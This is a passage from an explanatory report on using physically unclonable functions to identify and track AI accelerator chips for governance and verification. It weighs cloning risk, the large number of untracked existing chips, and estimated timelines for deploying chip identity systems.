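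Even a perfect key might not stay secret. Researchers have physically extracted the power-up patterns of some SRAM, so a PUF is not guaranteed to resist cloning by a well-funded laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for robust protection against tampering, potentially even by states. A PUF can provide only part of that protection.

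Finally, signatures from known accelerators provide no information about unknown ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million belong to owners in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Giving every new accelerator a PUF would not locate any of these older chips.

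New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. A PUF would help inspectors recognize the same die at each stage, but they would still have to count the wafers and watch the exits.

### How long it would take

Scher and Thiergart estimate that unique chip identifiers, based on a private key or a PUF, would take one to three years to design and implement. They rate this as highly feasible, meaning they know of no major technological hurdles. But they assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks, describe their assumptions as very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also note that many AI chips already have some form of identity, though whether it would survive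 an attack by a state is an open question.

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long it would take for accelerators with new built-in security hardware to displace older ones. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work on the new hardware. If they started in January 2027, the transition would end between the autumn of 2030 and late 2034.

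The two estimates are compatible, because a working identity system could exist years before most accelerators have it. Petrie and Aarne's design time covers a larger project than a PUF, including a processor that checks what the accelerator is doing. A company that licensed a qualified PUF for a chip it was already designing might need only the shortest time in that range. Doing so would not shorten the displacement time, which would get longer if growth in computing power slowed. The older accelerators would also still work, so an agreement that restricted smaller training runs would have to cover them for longer.

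Adding a separate security chip to existing accelerators could be faster. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developing such a chip and an enclosure that joins it to the accelerator would take one to two years, and that producing and installing them would take another year. The chip could use an older manufacturing process on which PUFs have a longer track record, but this approach would depend on the enclosure keeping the chip attached to the accelerator.

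IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year research program costing about $30 million to develop a combination of this kind, with attestation based on a "physically unclonable private key". The program would aim for a prototype tested in realistic conditions, which chip companies would then have to turn into a product. Manufacturing and replacement would take additional years.
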